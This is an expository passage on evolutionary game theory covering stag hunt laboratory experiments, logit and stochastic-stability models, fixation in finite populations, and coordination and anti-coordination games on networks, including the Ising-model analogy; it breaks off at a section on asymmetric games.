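To test whether the size of the interaction affects how people play, an experimenter has to change κ without moving x*. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) does this with three stag hunts. Payoffs are in cents, and A means hunting the stag.

| 4κ | a | b | c | d | h | stag, first round | stag, last round |
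|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | −7.5 | 53% | 5% |
| 25 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | −3.75 | 70% | 25% |
| 15 | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | −2.25 | 64% | 44% |

In all three games x* is 0.8, so hunting stag pays better only if the partner is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. The games differ in how much a wrong choice costs. If 60 per cent of the others hunt stag, a player who also hunts stag loses an average of 10 cents a round in the 50-cent game and 3 cents in the 15-cent game.

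The 192 participants played in groups of eight, with eight groups for each game. Every group played one game for 75 rounds, and participants played against a randomly chosen member of their group each round. In every game, more than half but fewer than 80 per cent of the participants began by hunting stag, so hare was the better reply. By the last round, stag hunting had nearly vanished in the 50-cent game but was still common in the 15-cent game.

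The larger incentive also changed play faster. By round 8, stag hunting had fallen to 31 per cent in the 50-cent game and 55 per cent in the 25-cent game, according to raw data later collected by Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. Devetag and Ortmann also report in *When and Why*, their survey of such experiments, that groups converged faster when the incentive was larger.

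The logit equation gives a prediction for each game once we fix the noise.

| 4κ | equilibria at K = 1 cent | equilibrium at K = 10 cents | observed, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 0, 83% and nearly 100% | 2% | 5% |
| 25 | about 0, 88% and 99% | 17% | 25% |
| 15 | about 0 | 33% | 44% |

At K = 1 cent, populations that start with the observed shares should abandon the stag in all three games, but this did not happen. At K = 10 cents the predictions are in the right order, and at 12 cents they are closer, at 4, 24 and 37 per cent. On this reading, many people in the 15-cent game kept hunting stag because the mistake cost them little.

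Groups differed widely around these averages, however. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, reports that the share of stag hunters in the last round had a standard deviation of 0.33 across the 24 groups. If everyone had chosen independently, with the average probability for their game, the standard deviation would have been about 0.21. Some groups evidently kept hunting stag while others gave up, so each group's history mattered more than it would in a single noisy equilibrium.

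### Payoffs that should not matter

The three games also differ in how much players gain from both hunting stag instead of both hunting hare. Because a stays at 45 cents while d falls, this gain is 5 cents in the 50-cent game, 25 cents in the 25-cent game and 33 cents in the 15-cent game. People may have kept hunting stag because success was worth more, not because mistakes cost less.

Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen tried to separate the two explanations in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. They measured the riskiness ratio, which is the range of payoffs a hare hunter can get divided by the range a stag hunter can get. In the games above, this ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.44 to 0.67 as the incentive shrinks. In terms of the coefficients, it equals |g − κ| / |g + κ|, so it depends on the cross coefficient.

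Dubois and colleagues used a rescaled copy of the 15-cent game and two games with a ratio of 0.25, all with x* = 0.8. Lowering the ratio while keeping the incentive, 4κ, constant sharply reduced stag hunting. Raising 4κ while keeping the ratio constant did not change how often people chose each strategy. Neither result fits the logit equation easily. Changing the ratio did not change h or κ, so the equation predicts no effect. Raising the incentive increased h and κ together, so the equation predicts an effect unless the noise rose in proportion. But Dubois and colleagues did confirm that with a larger incentive people played best replies more often and reacted more to the history of play.

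The effect of g is especially clear in two games that Silva highlights. Both have an h of −0.5 and a κ of 6, so the incentives are identical, but the gain from matching on stag instead of hare is 1 point in one game and 71 in the other. With the small gain, the share of stag choices fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 50 per cent in round 75. With the large gain, it rose from 81 to 88 per cent. When Silva pooled ten experiments with 182 sessions, 4κ had no detectable relation to first-round choices and a weak negative relation to last-round choices.

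Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. Five of the payoff tables have x* = 0.8. Dividing 4κ by a − d makes these tables comparable across currencies and scales.

| games | 4κ divided by a − d | stag, round 1 | stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 15-cent game and its rescaled copy | 0.45 | 75% | 71% |
| the 25-cent game | 1 | 70% | 55% |
| the two games with a ratio of 0.25 | 1.9 | 72% | 55% |
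| one game from three other experiments | 5 | 41% | 13% |
| the 50-cent game | 10 | 53% | 31% |

Stag hunting tends to be less common when the incentive is large compared with the gain from a better match. One experiment is an exception, probably because the same players met more often. Its groups of eight played 75 rounds, so each pair met about ten times, while pairs in the other three experiments met at most twice. Dal Bó and colleagues found that, among games with this mixed point, people hunted stag more when they could expect to meet the same partner more often.

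They also ran an experiment in which 70 people played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a relationship. Players always earned 90 points each if both hunted stag and 60 each if both hunted hare. These four pairs show what happened by round 15 in games with nearly the same x* but different sizes of κ.

| x* | 4κ in points | stag, round 15 |
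|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.53 | 55 and 95 | 36% and 19% |
| 0.44 and 0.43 | 45 and 115 | 84% and 57% |
| 0.40 and 0.38 | 75 and 105 | 80% and 91% |
| 0.31 and 0.32 | 65 and 95 | 96% and 96% |

When x* is below one half, stag is the safer choice and the logit equation predicts that a larger κ favours it. The 84 and 57 per cent figures contradict this, and the other pairs give mixed results. The mixed point predicted choices much better. Across the 16 games, players hunted stag more often as x* fell, although stag hunting did not switch from rare to common at one half.

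This experiment is limited evidence about any one game, because people hunted stag more in a game when the neighbouring games on the screen favoured stag. New participants who played only one of the games per round also hunted stag far more often than the people who faced all 16.

One possible reason that g affects people's choices, even though it affects nobody's best reply, is that people in a small group can influence partners they will meet again. Converting a partner from hare to stag is worth a − b = 2(g + κ) to a stag hunter, which is 14 points in the first of Silva's two games and 84 in the second. Another possible reason is that people expect others to be drawn to a much better outcome, which makes stag the best reply. This can happen even between strangers.

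Noise can also help a pair reach the better outcome. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), two simulated learners play a stag hunt repeatedly without knowing the payoffs, and they settle on hunting stag when they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes. The logit equilibrium, by contrast, averages over a large population whose members know what each strategy pays.

### Attackers and defenders

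Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tested the effect of the size of κ in a game where g cannot make one outcome more attractive than another. Ten attackers each choose one of two targets to hit, and ten defenders each choose one to guard. Attackers earn more when fewer defenders guard the target they hit, and defenders earn more when more attackers hit the target they guard. Players also earn a reward for choosing the same target as others on their own side.

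This last reward creates an ordinary coordination game within each side. If it pays C for a match and nothing for a mismatch, κ is C/2. Stephenson set C at zero, 0.20 and 2.40 dollars a minute, making κ zero, 0.10 and 1.20. As he raised C, he lowered the stakes between the two sides, which kept equilibrium earnings at 2.50 dollars a minute. In each version, the only equilibrium is for both sides to split evenly between the targets.

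Theories with the same equilibrium make different predictions about whether people will stay near it. By the usual test of evolutionary stability, any positive κ makes the even split unstable. Rules that have players switch only to better-paying strategies predict endless cycles for any positive κ, with larger swings when κ is larger. Under the logit rule, the even split is unstable only if κ exceeds K, because, as with drivers, a small lead on one side produces a response κ/K times as large on that side. The conflict between the sides makes the two shares circle the even split, but does not by itself push them further away.

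In each of six sessions, 20 people played eight 40-second periods and could adjust their choices continuously. The distance between the actual shares and the even split averaged 0.067 with no reward for matching, 0.071 with the weak reward and 0.226 with the strong one, out of a possible 0.71. Stephenson estimated K at about 0.60 dollars a minute, between the weak κ of 0.10 and the strong κ of 1.20. The results therefore agree with the logit threshold and not with the theories that treat every positive κ alike.

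The logit rule was less accurate about the size of the cycles. It predicted a distance of 0.411 for the strong reward, almost twice what Stephenson observed, and zero for the other two versions. Some wandering around the even split was expected, because ten players a side are too few to match the smooth paths of the theory. The estimate of K also comes from the same six sessions as the distances, and only two sessions used each version. Participants often switched to the strategy that was paying less, which the rival rules exclude, and this finding does not depend on the estimate.

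Stephenson's review describes a hawk–dove experiment by Volker Benndorf and Ismael Martinez-Martinez in which people in a single mixed population played hawk less often than the replicator equation predicts. The logit rule gives the same bias when the mixed point is above one half, because noise pulls the share of hawks down towards one half.

### Counting mistakes and adding up their cost

When κ is positive and large compared with the noise, a population can stay at either of two equilibria for a long time, until a run of mistakes carries it past the threshold to the other one. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Peyton Young, 1993) used this fact to predict where populations spend most of their time.

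In these models players usually choose a best reply but occasionally make a mistake, and the probability of a mistake is about the same however much payoff the player loses by it. Players respond to the current population in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model and to a sample of past play in Young's. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare. One finds the stochastically stable equilibrium by counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium.

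Suppose that eight people play one of the games of Battalio and colleagues, revising their choices one at a time, and that all of them are hunting stag. The first to switch to hares makes a mistake, because the other seven all hunt stag. So does the second, because six of the other seven (86 per cent) still do. When the third chooses, only five of the other seven (71 per cent) hunt stag, which is below the threshold, so switching is the best reply. Leaving the stag equilibrium therefore takes two mistakes and, by the same reasoning, leaving the hare equilibrium takes six. If one choice in ten is a mistake, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 100 and the chance of six in a row is 1 in 1,000,000, so in the long run the group almost always hunts hares.

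This count is the same for all three games because it depends only on x*. In a large population, a fraction x* must err to leave B and a fraction 1 − x* must err to leave A, so A is stochastically stable if x* is below one half. This holds when h is positive, whatever the size of κ, and A is then the risk-dominant choice.

Under the logit rule, both the number of mistakes and the cost of each one matter. In the 50-cent game, the first mistake costs 10 cents and the second costs about 2.9 cents.

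| 4κ | mistakes needed to leave stag | their total cost | chance that two people revising in turn both switch, at K = 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 12.9 cents | 0.13% |
| 25 | 2 | 6.4 cents | 2.5% |
| 15 | 2 | 3.9 cents | 7.2% |

Leaving the hare equilibrium costs 133 cents in the 50-cent game, 66 in the 25-cent game and 40 in the 15-cent game. In all three games the group still spends most of its time hunting hares, but how long it can stay at the stag equilibrium now depends heavily on κ.

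In a large population, leaving the equilibrium where everyone plays A has a cost of 2κ(1 − x*)² per member, and leaving B has a cost of 2κx*² per member. The equilibrium with the higher cost of leaving is again the risk-dominant one, so both approaches select the same equilibrium. When K is small, the waiting time before an escape grows roughly in proportion to e^(total cost/K). Doubling every payoff is equivalent to halving the noise, and it roughly squares the waiting time. In large populations, the wait can be so long that the initial choices effectively determine the outcome.

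Whether people make a mistake less often when they lose more payoff by it is a question about behaviour, and the answer matters for the theory. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that if the rate of mistakes may vary freely with the state of the population, some choice of rates can make any of the strict equilibria stochastically stable. Stephenson cites an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary in which people departed from their best reply less often when its payoff was higher, while the payoff from the alternative made no difference. This contradicts the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely, but it does not quite fit the logit rule either, under which only the difference between the payoffs matters.

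### A single mutant in a finite population

Chance also matters when animals inherit strategies or people copy each other, because in a finite population a strategy can spread or vanish by luck. Suppose one mutant appears in a population of N. If its strategy has the same payoff as everyone else's, the chance that its descendants eventually take over is 1/N, since each of the N individuals is equally likely to found the future population. Selection favours the mutant if its chance is higher than 1/N.

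Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki and colleagues showed in 2004 that, in a coordination game with large N and weak selection, selection favours a single A mutant when x* is less than 1/3. This one-third rule is stricter than risk dominance, which requires only that x* be below 1/2.

The third comes from how much each stage of the invasion counts. A mutant strategy that takes over must pass through every share between 0 and 1, but its payoff advantage at a low share affects more of the remaining journey than its advantage near the end. Under weak selection, the advantage at share x gets a weight of 1 − x, and the average of x with these weights is 1/3. Because A's advantage is a straight line in x, only its value at x = 1/3 matters. This value is 2(h − κ/3), so the mutant's chance of taking over is approximately

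1/N + w(h − κ/3),

where w measures the strength of selection. A positive κ therefore lowers the chance for a newcomer, and a negative one raises it.

In a game where matching on A pays 3, matching on B pays 2 and a mismatch pays nothing, h is 0.25, κ is 1.25 and x* is 2/5. A is risk-dominant, but h is less than κ/3 = 0.42, so selection works against a lone A mutant among B players. It also works against a lone B mutant among A players. If matching on A instead pays 10 and matching on B pays 1, h is 2.25 and κ/3 is 0.92, so a lone A mutant has better odds of taking over than chance alone would give it.

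The condition h > κ/3 also applies to anti-coordination games. When κ is negative and h is smaller in size than a third of κ, selection favours a rare mutant of either type. The hawk–dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury of 6 is on the border for hawks, since h and κ/3 both equal −0.25. Doves are well inside the range where selection favours them.

The one-third rule applies only while selection is weak, and stronger selection makes the barrier at x* much harder to pass. In a group of 20 hunters playing a game with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, each hunter compares themselves with a random member of the group and copies that person with the logit probability. One hunter plays a different strategy from the other 19.

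| noise K | chance that one stag hunter takes over | chance that one hare hunter takes over |
|---|---|---|
| no difference in payoffs | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 1 in 11 million | 1.5% |

At K = 1 a group of either kind resists a single newcomer, but a group of stag hunters is much easier to invade.

### How long two types can coexist

In an anti-coordination game, the replicator equation leads to a permanent mixture of types. A finite population without mutation cannot keep this mixture forever, because chance eventually eliminates one type. Tibor Antal and István Scheuring showed in 2006 that the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with population size.

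The escape formula, with κ replaced by its absolute value, gives the rate at which the wait for one type to die out grows with population size. In hawk–dove with a prize of 2 and an injury of 6, the barrier to losing the hawks is 2 × 0.75 × (1/3)², or about 0.17 per animal. The barrier to losing the doves is four times as high, so the hawks are far more likely to die out than the doves. If animals copy each other with the logit probability and K is 1, every ten additional animals multiply the wait by about five. For a population of 100, the exponential factor is about 17 million. Without selection, one type usually disappears within a number of generations similar to the population size.

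If the prize and the injury both double, every ten additional animals multiply the wait by about 28 instead of five.

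## Neighbours on a network

In a well-mixed population everyone faces the same mixture of strategies, described by a single share x. People who deal mostly with the same few neighbours can face very different mixtures within one population. To study this, theorists place each player at a node of a network. She plays the game with everyone she is linked to, uses the same strategy against all of them, and adds up the payoffs.

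If n of her z neighbours play A, A's advantage over B is 2hz + 2κ(2n − z). This is zero when n/z equals x*, so the mixed point is now a threshold for the share of her own neighbours who play A. A is the best reply above the threshold if κ is positive and below it if κ is negative. Because n is a whole number, many changes in the payoffs leave her best reply unchanged. In the stag hunt with x* = 2/3, a hunter with four neighbours does best to hunt stag if at least three of them do, and the same is true for any x* between 1/2 and 3/4.

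### One potential for the whole network

The potential of a pair, which changes by exactly what a player gains or loses by switching, can be written as

h(s + s′) + κ·s·s′,

where s and s′ are +1 for A and −1 for B. Adding up the potentials of all the links gives a potential U for the network. A player's switch affects only her own links, so U changes by her total gain or loss.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) notes that a physical system can typically be characterised by the maximum or minimum of a single function. A game usually has a separate function for each player to maximise, and each player's move changes the payoffs available to the others. A symmetric two-strategy game avoids this difficulty because it has a potential, a single function that increases whenever a player switches strategy to raise their own payoff.

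The potential need not be highest where the players earn most. The two players' payoffs on a link add up to 2m + (h + g)(s + s′) + 2κ·s·s′, which depends on the cross coefficient g, while the potential does not. In the prisoner's dilemma with the encyclopedia's scores, h is −0.75 and h + g is 0.5, so the potential is highest when everyone confesses, although total earnings are highest when nobody does.

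### The match with a magnet

In the Ising model, each pair of neighbouring spins contributes −J·s·s′ to the energy of a magnet, where J is the strength of the coupling between them, and each spin contributes −s times the external magnetic field. A magnet tends towards low energy while the players tend towards high potential, so the energy corresponds to −U, which has the same formula with κ in place of J and h times the number of neighbours in place of the field.

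The match also holds when players' choices are noisy. Suppose that players revise one at a time by the logit rule, under which the odds of choosing A over B are e^(D/K), where D is A's advantage. If two arrangements of the network differ in only one player's choice, the ratio of their long-run probabilities is e^(ΔU/K), where ΔU is the difference between their potentials. The long-run probability of any arrangement is therefore proportional to e^(U/K), where U is its potential. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, with K as the temperature. The economist Lawrence Blume brought it into game theory in 1993.

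The smallest example is two drivers who meet only each other. When they choose a side of the road, κ is 1/2, so the potential is 1/2 if they match and −1/2 if they do not. At K = 1/2, each matched arrangement is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as each mismatched one, so the drivers match 88 per cent of the time.

### Domains and chessboards

Most simulations use a square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours. With a positive κ, neighbours tend to agree, and a population that starts at random soon divides into uniform patches, or domains. Only players on the borders between domains have a reason to change. If h is zero, the borders wander and straighten, small domains disappear, and the typical width of the remaining domains grows with the square root of time. Szabó and Borsos cite simulations without noise in which about a third of the runs got stuck in stripes with perfectly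 straight borders.

If h is not zero, straight borders can stop the risk-dominant strategy too. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, a stag hunter beside a straight border has one neighbour who hunts hares and three who hunt stag, so she does not switch. A square block of four hare hunters is also stable, since each has two neighbours who hunt hares. In a similar stag hunt, Szabó and Borsos show that a random start with equal numbers of both types led everyone to the risk-dominant strategy. When only 2 per cent of players began with that strategy, they mostly died out, but rectangular blocks of them survived, and could expand if a few others with the same strategy stood along their edges.

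A little noise lets the blocks of hare hunters grow. If one stag hunter on the border switches to hare by mistake, she loses 1 point in total. The stag hunters beside her on the border now have two hare-hunting neighbours each, so they gain 2 points by switching, and the rest of the row follows one by one.

Noise can even create such a block in a population where everyone hunts stag. The first hunter to switch by mistake loses 4 points, the second and third lose 1 each if they are next to the first, and the fourth, who completes the square, gains by switching. The barrier is therefore 6 points, or 1.5 if each hunter's payoff is averaged over her four neighbours, however large the population is. With the same averaging, the barrier in a well-mixed population of 1,000 is about 167. Raducha and San Miguel (2022) recount in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* that early work on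 players arranged in a circle answered the objection that large populations would take far too long to reach the predicted equilibrium.

When κ is negative, neighbours tend to differ. Every player can differ from all four neighbours if the population forms a chessboard, with A on the white squares and B on the black ones. The chessboard has the highest potential in every anti-coordination game and in no other type. It can also change the share of each strategy. In hawk–dove with a prize of 2 and an injury of 6, a well-mixed population settles at one-third hawks, whereas half of the animals on a chessboard are hawks. Nobody fights on the chessboard, so the average payoff per meeting is 1 instead of 2/3, but the doves earn nothing.

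There are two possible chessboard patterns, since A can occupy either colour. A random start produces patches of both, and some neighbours match on the borders between patches. Szabó and Borsos found that these borders freeze if h is not zero. If h is zero, players on the borders often earn the same from either action. If they sometimes switch when indifferent, the borders move until one pattern covers the whole network.

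### Why both signs have the same critical noise

On a square lattice with h = 0, uniform order under a positive κ breaks down at the same noise level as chessboard order under a negative κ of equal size. Swapping the names A and B for the players on the black squares turns a uniform population into a chessboard. Every link joins a white square to a black one, so the swap changes the sign of the product s·s′ on every link. If κ changes sign as well, the potential of every arrangement stays the same, and so does its probability.

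The physicists Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found this level in 1941 by comparing two ways of adding up e^(U/K) over all arrangements. At low noise, the main contributions come from small islands of one strategy surrounded by the other, and each link on an island's edge contributes a factor of e^(−2κ/K). At high noise, the sum can be rewritten as a sum over closed loops of links, with a factor of tanh(κ/K) for each link. The outline of an island is also a closed loop, so the two sums have the same form. If order breaks down at only one noise level, it must be the level at which the factors are equal:

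e^(−2κ/K) = tanh(κ/K).

Writing y for the left side turns the right side into (1 − y)/(1 + y). This gives y² + 2y − 1 = 0, so y = √2 − 1 and

K = 2κ/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.27κ.

Lars Onsager's exact solution of the model confirmed the result in 1944. It also shows how abrupt the change is. When K is twice κ, about 96 per cent of a large population plays the majority strategy. At 2.2 times κ the figure is 89 per cent, and above 2.27 times κ neither strategy has a lasting majority. Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates*, simulated the negative case with a payoff of 1 when players differ and 0 when they match, which makes κ = −1/2. The chessboard disappeared at K = 1.13, as the formula predicts.

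Order on a lattice breaks down at a lower noise level K than the well-mixed theory predicts, because a few mistakes in one place can change the actions of most of a player's neighbours. The theory puts the limit at κ if payoffs are averages, or at 4κ if they are sums over four partners. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, any noise above zero eventually destroys order, because a single break is enough to separate two opposite domains.

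The equivalence between the signs depends on h being zero. If h favours A, swapping the names on the black squares produces an incentive that favours A on white squares and B on black ones, which is a different game. The effects of h therefore differ:

- With a positive κ, even a small h makes one uniform state better than the other. There is then no sharp breakdown, and the favoured strategy keeps a majority at every noise level.
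- With a negative κ, h favours neither chessboard over the other, because both contain equal numbers of A and B players. The breakdown remains sharp but happens at a lower noise level.

Below the critical noise, a finite population can still move between its two ordered states. Szabó and Borsos simulated a 10 by 10 lattice with κ = −0.25, h = 0 and K = 0.5. It switched from one chessboard pattern to the other about once every 30,000 rounds, where a round gives each player one chance to revise on average. The wait between switches grew exponentially with the length of the lattice's side. In a well-mixed population the wait grows much faster, exponentially with the number of players.

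### Three players who cannot all differ

The relabelling trick also requires that the network's points can be coloured white and black so that every link joins the two colours. A triangle cannot be coloured this way. Three players who all want to match can all play A, but if they all want to differ, two of them must still choose the same strategy, leaving at least one link unsatisfied. Physicists call this frustration. It arises in any network containing a loop with an odd number of links, since A and B cannot alternate all the way round. Social networks have many such loops, because two friends of one person are often friends with each other.

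When κ is negative, at least a third of the links on a triangular lattice must be unsatisfied, since every link belongs to two triangles. Wannier showed in 1950 that when h is zero, the number of arrangements that reach this minimum grows exponentially with the size of the lattice. The population therefore has no single pattern to settle into and does not order at any noise level above zero. When κ is positive, the triangular lattice orders at a higher noise level than the square one, because each player has six neighbours to agree with instead of four.

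When κ is negative, satisfying every link means colouring the points of the network with two colours so that no two neighbours share one. It is easy to check whether such a colouring exists by colouring one point, giving its neighbours the other colour, and continuing until a conflict appears or no points are left. If none exists, one can look for the colouring that satisfies the most links, a problem known as maximum cut. When h is zero, U is the number of mismatched links minus the number of matched links, multiplied by the size of κ, so the arrangement with the highest potential is a maximum cut.

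No known method finds a maximum cut efficiently on every network. But at any equilibrium with h = 0, selfish players satisfy at least half of all links, because a player who differed from fewer than half of her neighbours would switch. Some equilibria satisfy only half. If four players in a ring play A, A, B and B, they satisfy two of the four links and nobody gains by switching alone, although A, B, A, B would satisfy all four. Players who want to match can get stuck in the same arrangement, but they can tell without calculation that everyone making the same choice would be best.

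Xia and colleagues counted the equilibria in networks of 30 players with four neighbours on average by checking all the arrangements of strategies, more than a billion for each network. As they increased clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be linked to each other, the number of equilibria fell in coordination games and rose in anti-coordination games. Players in a tightly linked group usually settle on one strategy if they want to match, but if they want to differ, the group must contain both strategies, and there are many ways to divide it. Concentrating the links on a few hubs reduced the number of equilibria in both kinds of game, because most players then respond to the same few hubs.

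### Replying to neighbours or copying them

Players who give best replies eventually stop switching if they revise one at a time and switch only when they gain. This is because each switch raises the potential U, and a finite network has only finitely many arrangements. If h is zero, each switch also raises the number of satisfied links by at least one, so there cannot be more switches than links.

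Ramazi, Riehl and Cao proved a more general result in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* (2016), where players can have different payoffs. Each player has her own threshold, and she either takes an action when enough neighbours take it or avoids it when too many do. If all the players are of the same kind, they always reach an equilibrium, whatever the network and the thresholds. The potential still works for players who revise one at a time, because dividing each player's payoffs by the size of her own κ does not change her choices. Every link then has a coupling of +1 if the players are of the first kind, or −1 if they are of the second, and the thresholds affect only the field.

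The theorem also holds when revision is partly simultaneous. It can fail when revision is fully simultaneous, as when two drivers on opposite sides of the road both swap sides at every step. Ramazi and colleagues conclude that irregular networks and varied thresholds cannot cause endless cycles without another factor, such as imitation or a mixture of players who want to match and players who want to differ.

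Imitation breaks the link between κ and the pattern because a player who copies a successful neighbour compares her own payoff with that of someone in different surroundings. Suppose each resident shares a porch with each of four neighbours, and shovelling costs 3.5 in the snowdrift game with diminishing returns. Then a = 1.5, b = 0.5, c = 4 and d = 0, and κ is −0.75. A lone shoveller earns 0.5 from each neighbour, 2 in all. She would earn nothing if she stopped, so shovelling is her best reply. But each of her neighbours earns 4 from her shovelling, and if she copies one of them, nobody shovels.

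Many biologists had concluded from the prisoner's dilemma that fixed neighbours help cooperators, who can survive by forming compact clusters that limit their contact with defectors. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that fixed neighbours often have the opposite effect in the snowdrift game. On a lattice where players copied better-paid neighbours, there were often fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population, and sometimes none. Hauert's simulation site EvoLudo demonstrates both effects. Its prisoner's dilemma has T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r depends on the cost of cooperating relative to the benefit, so κ is always 0. Players who chose best replies would stop cooperating immediately, but cooperation can survive when r is small if players copy their neighbours. For animals that play hawk or dove with some probability, EvoLudo reports that fixed neighbours reduce cooperation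 if the whole population updates at once.

A chessboard pattern is especially easy to disrupt by copying, because every player's neighbours play the other strategy, so copying any of them creates a match. In the simulations by Szabó and colleagues with κ = −1/2, players who considered their own payoffs formed the chessboard, while players who copied neighbours did not.

Under another rule, two neighbours revised together to raise their joint payoff. This produced the chessboard in the same game, and also in a prisoner's dilemma on the border with the snowdrift game (R = 1, S = 0 and P = 0), where cooperators and defectors alternated once T passed 1.41 at K = 0.25. Players who revised alone did not form this pattern, and only about 23 per cent of them cooperated when T was high. The cross coefficient g cannot affect the choice of a player who revises alone, but it enters the joint payoff of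 a pair.

A payment that depends only on the neighbour's choice also affects copying in coordination games. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, suppose each hunter has four neighbours and a straight border separates stag hunters from hare hunters. Along the border, stag hunters earn 12 and hare hunters earn 9. A hare hunter there who copies her best-paid neighbour therefore switches to stag, although her best reply is to keep hunting hares. If the landowner pays every hunter 3 points for each neighbour who hunts hares, h and κ stay the same, but stag hunters on the border now earn 15 and hare hunters earn 18, so hare hunting spreads instead.

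Raducha and San Miguel studied coordination games on random networks in which all players have the same number of neighbours. Populations favoured the risk-dominant strategy when players chose best replies, and also when they copied a random neighbour with a probability proportional to the gain in payoff. When players always copied their best-paid neighbour, they could coordinate on the payoff-dominant strategy, but only if they had fewer than a certain number of neighbours. When players have many neighbours, their surroundings become alike, and copying the best-paid neighbour is nearly the same as choosing the best reply.

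Copying the best-paid neighbour also makes agreement harder when the two strategies are equally good. Raducha and San Miguel ran 500 simulations of 1,000 players for each number of neighbours. Under the other two rules, everyone could settle on the same choice with as few as four neighbours each, although best replies often failed to produce agreement when the number of neighbours was small and odd. Players who copied the best-paid neighbour sometimes all agreed with 15 neighbours each, but could still get stuck in disagreement with 60.

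### People who must agree or differ

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, gave the same 36 University of Pennsylvania students both kinds of task on the same networks. The students sat at separate computers, and each could see only the colours that their network neighbours had chosen. The consensus task required everyone to choose the same one of nine colours, while the colouring task required each person to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had. Everyone earned 2 dollars if the whole group succeeded within three minutes, and nothing otherwise.

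Each network began as a chain of six groups of six people, with everyone in a group linked to each other and a single link joining each group to the next. The researchers then took each link within a group and, with probability q, moved one end to a random person. At q = 0 the groups were intact, and at q = 1 most links were random and many connected distant parts of the chain. Every network had 95 links. The researchers made three networks for each of six values of q, and the participants attempted each task once on each of the 18 networks.

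The group solved all 18 colouring problems and 17 of the 18 consensus problems. As q rose, the long-distance links sped up consensus and slowed down colouring.

| | few rewired links (q up to 0.2) | many rewired links (q of 0.4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| consensus | slower | faster |
| colouring | faster | slower |

Each comparison between columns was statistically significant (P < 0.02), as was the finding that consensus took longer than colouring when few links were rewired. The evidence that colouring took longer when many links were rewired was weaker (P < 0.07).

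In the consensus task, the groups behaved much like domains on a lattice. Each quickly settled on a colour, the network soon had only two or three colours left, and the groups spent most of the remaining time competing with each other. Long-distance links break up such domains, as they do in the Ising model, where a few random shortcuts let even a ring stay ordered. With more shortcuts, the ring stays ordered under more noise.

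Intact groups make colouring easier. Six people who are all linked to one another need six different colours, and they can work out who takes which among themselves, since both people involved in any conflict within the group can see it. Conflicts between groups can arise on only five links. With many long-distance links, a change that resolves one conflict can create another far away.

For a computer that can see the whole network, consensus is trivial, while colouring is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. People who saw only their neighbours were nonetheless faster at colouring when few links had been moved. Judd and colleagues simulated players who chose the colour that conflicted with the fewest neighbours, and these simulations reproduced the opposite effects of q, though not the exact times.

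The experiment differs from the two-strategy games in ways that could matter. Participants earned money only if the whole network succeeded, so someone might accept a conflict for a while to help others. In colouring, they also received only the minimum number of colours the network required. Intact groups need six, but a rewired network may need fewer, so having fewer colours may explain some of the extra difficulty at high q. Judd and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding links made colouring easier, but this experiment kept the number of links constant and changed only their positions.

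Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of two-strategy games, without the change in the number of colours. Coordination took longer to reach equilibrium when the average path between players was longer, and anti-coordination took less time. They found the same relationship in 20 real networks, including friendships in a karate club and associations among wild zebras. Rewiring shortens paths, so it should speed up agreement and slow down differentiation, as it did among the students.

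People outside the laboratory can also change whom they deal with. The experiment in *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* (2023) compared fixed links, links that changed at random and links that participants chose. Of 244 networks, 69 per cent reached consensus, 26 per cent lost participants before finishing and 5 per cent had not agreed after 50 rounds. Groups that chose their own links reached consensus faster than groups with fixed links. The comparison with randomly changing links was inconclusive. More participants dropped out when they had to choose their links, which makes the estimates less certain.

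## Players in different roles

A buyer and a seller, or a predator and its prey, cannot read their payoffs from the same table. Each needs a separate table with its own four coefficients. Let s1 and s2 be the choices of players 1 and 2, written +1 for A and −1 for B as before. Then:

- player 1 earns m1 + h1·s1 + g1·s2 + κ1·s1·s2
- player 2 earns m2 + h2·s2 + g2·s1 + κ2·s1·s2

In a symmetric game the two players have identical coefficients, so κ1 = κ2. When the players have different roles, one can gain from matching while the other gains from differing.

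### Renaming one player's strategies

If we swap the names A and B for player 2 only, s2 changes sign everywhere, so κ1, κ2, h2 and g1 also change sign. The players still have the same options and payoffs.

In the narrow lane, both coefficients are −5/4. If the lane is on a hill, we can describe each driver's options as "the uphill car goes first" and "the downhill car goes first". Each cell lists the uphill driver's payoff first.

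| | downhill driver acts on "uphill car first" | downhill driver acts on "downhill car first" |
|---|---|---|
| uphill driver acts on "uphill car first" | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| uphill driver acts on "downhill car first" | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

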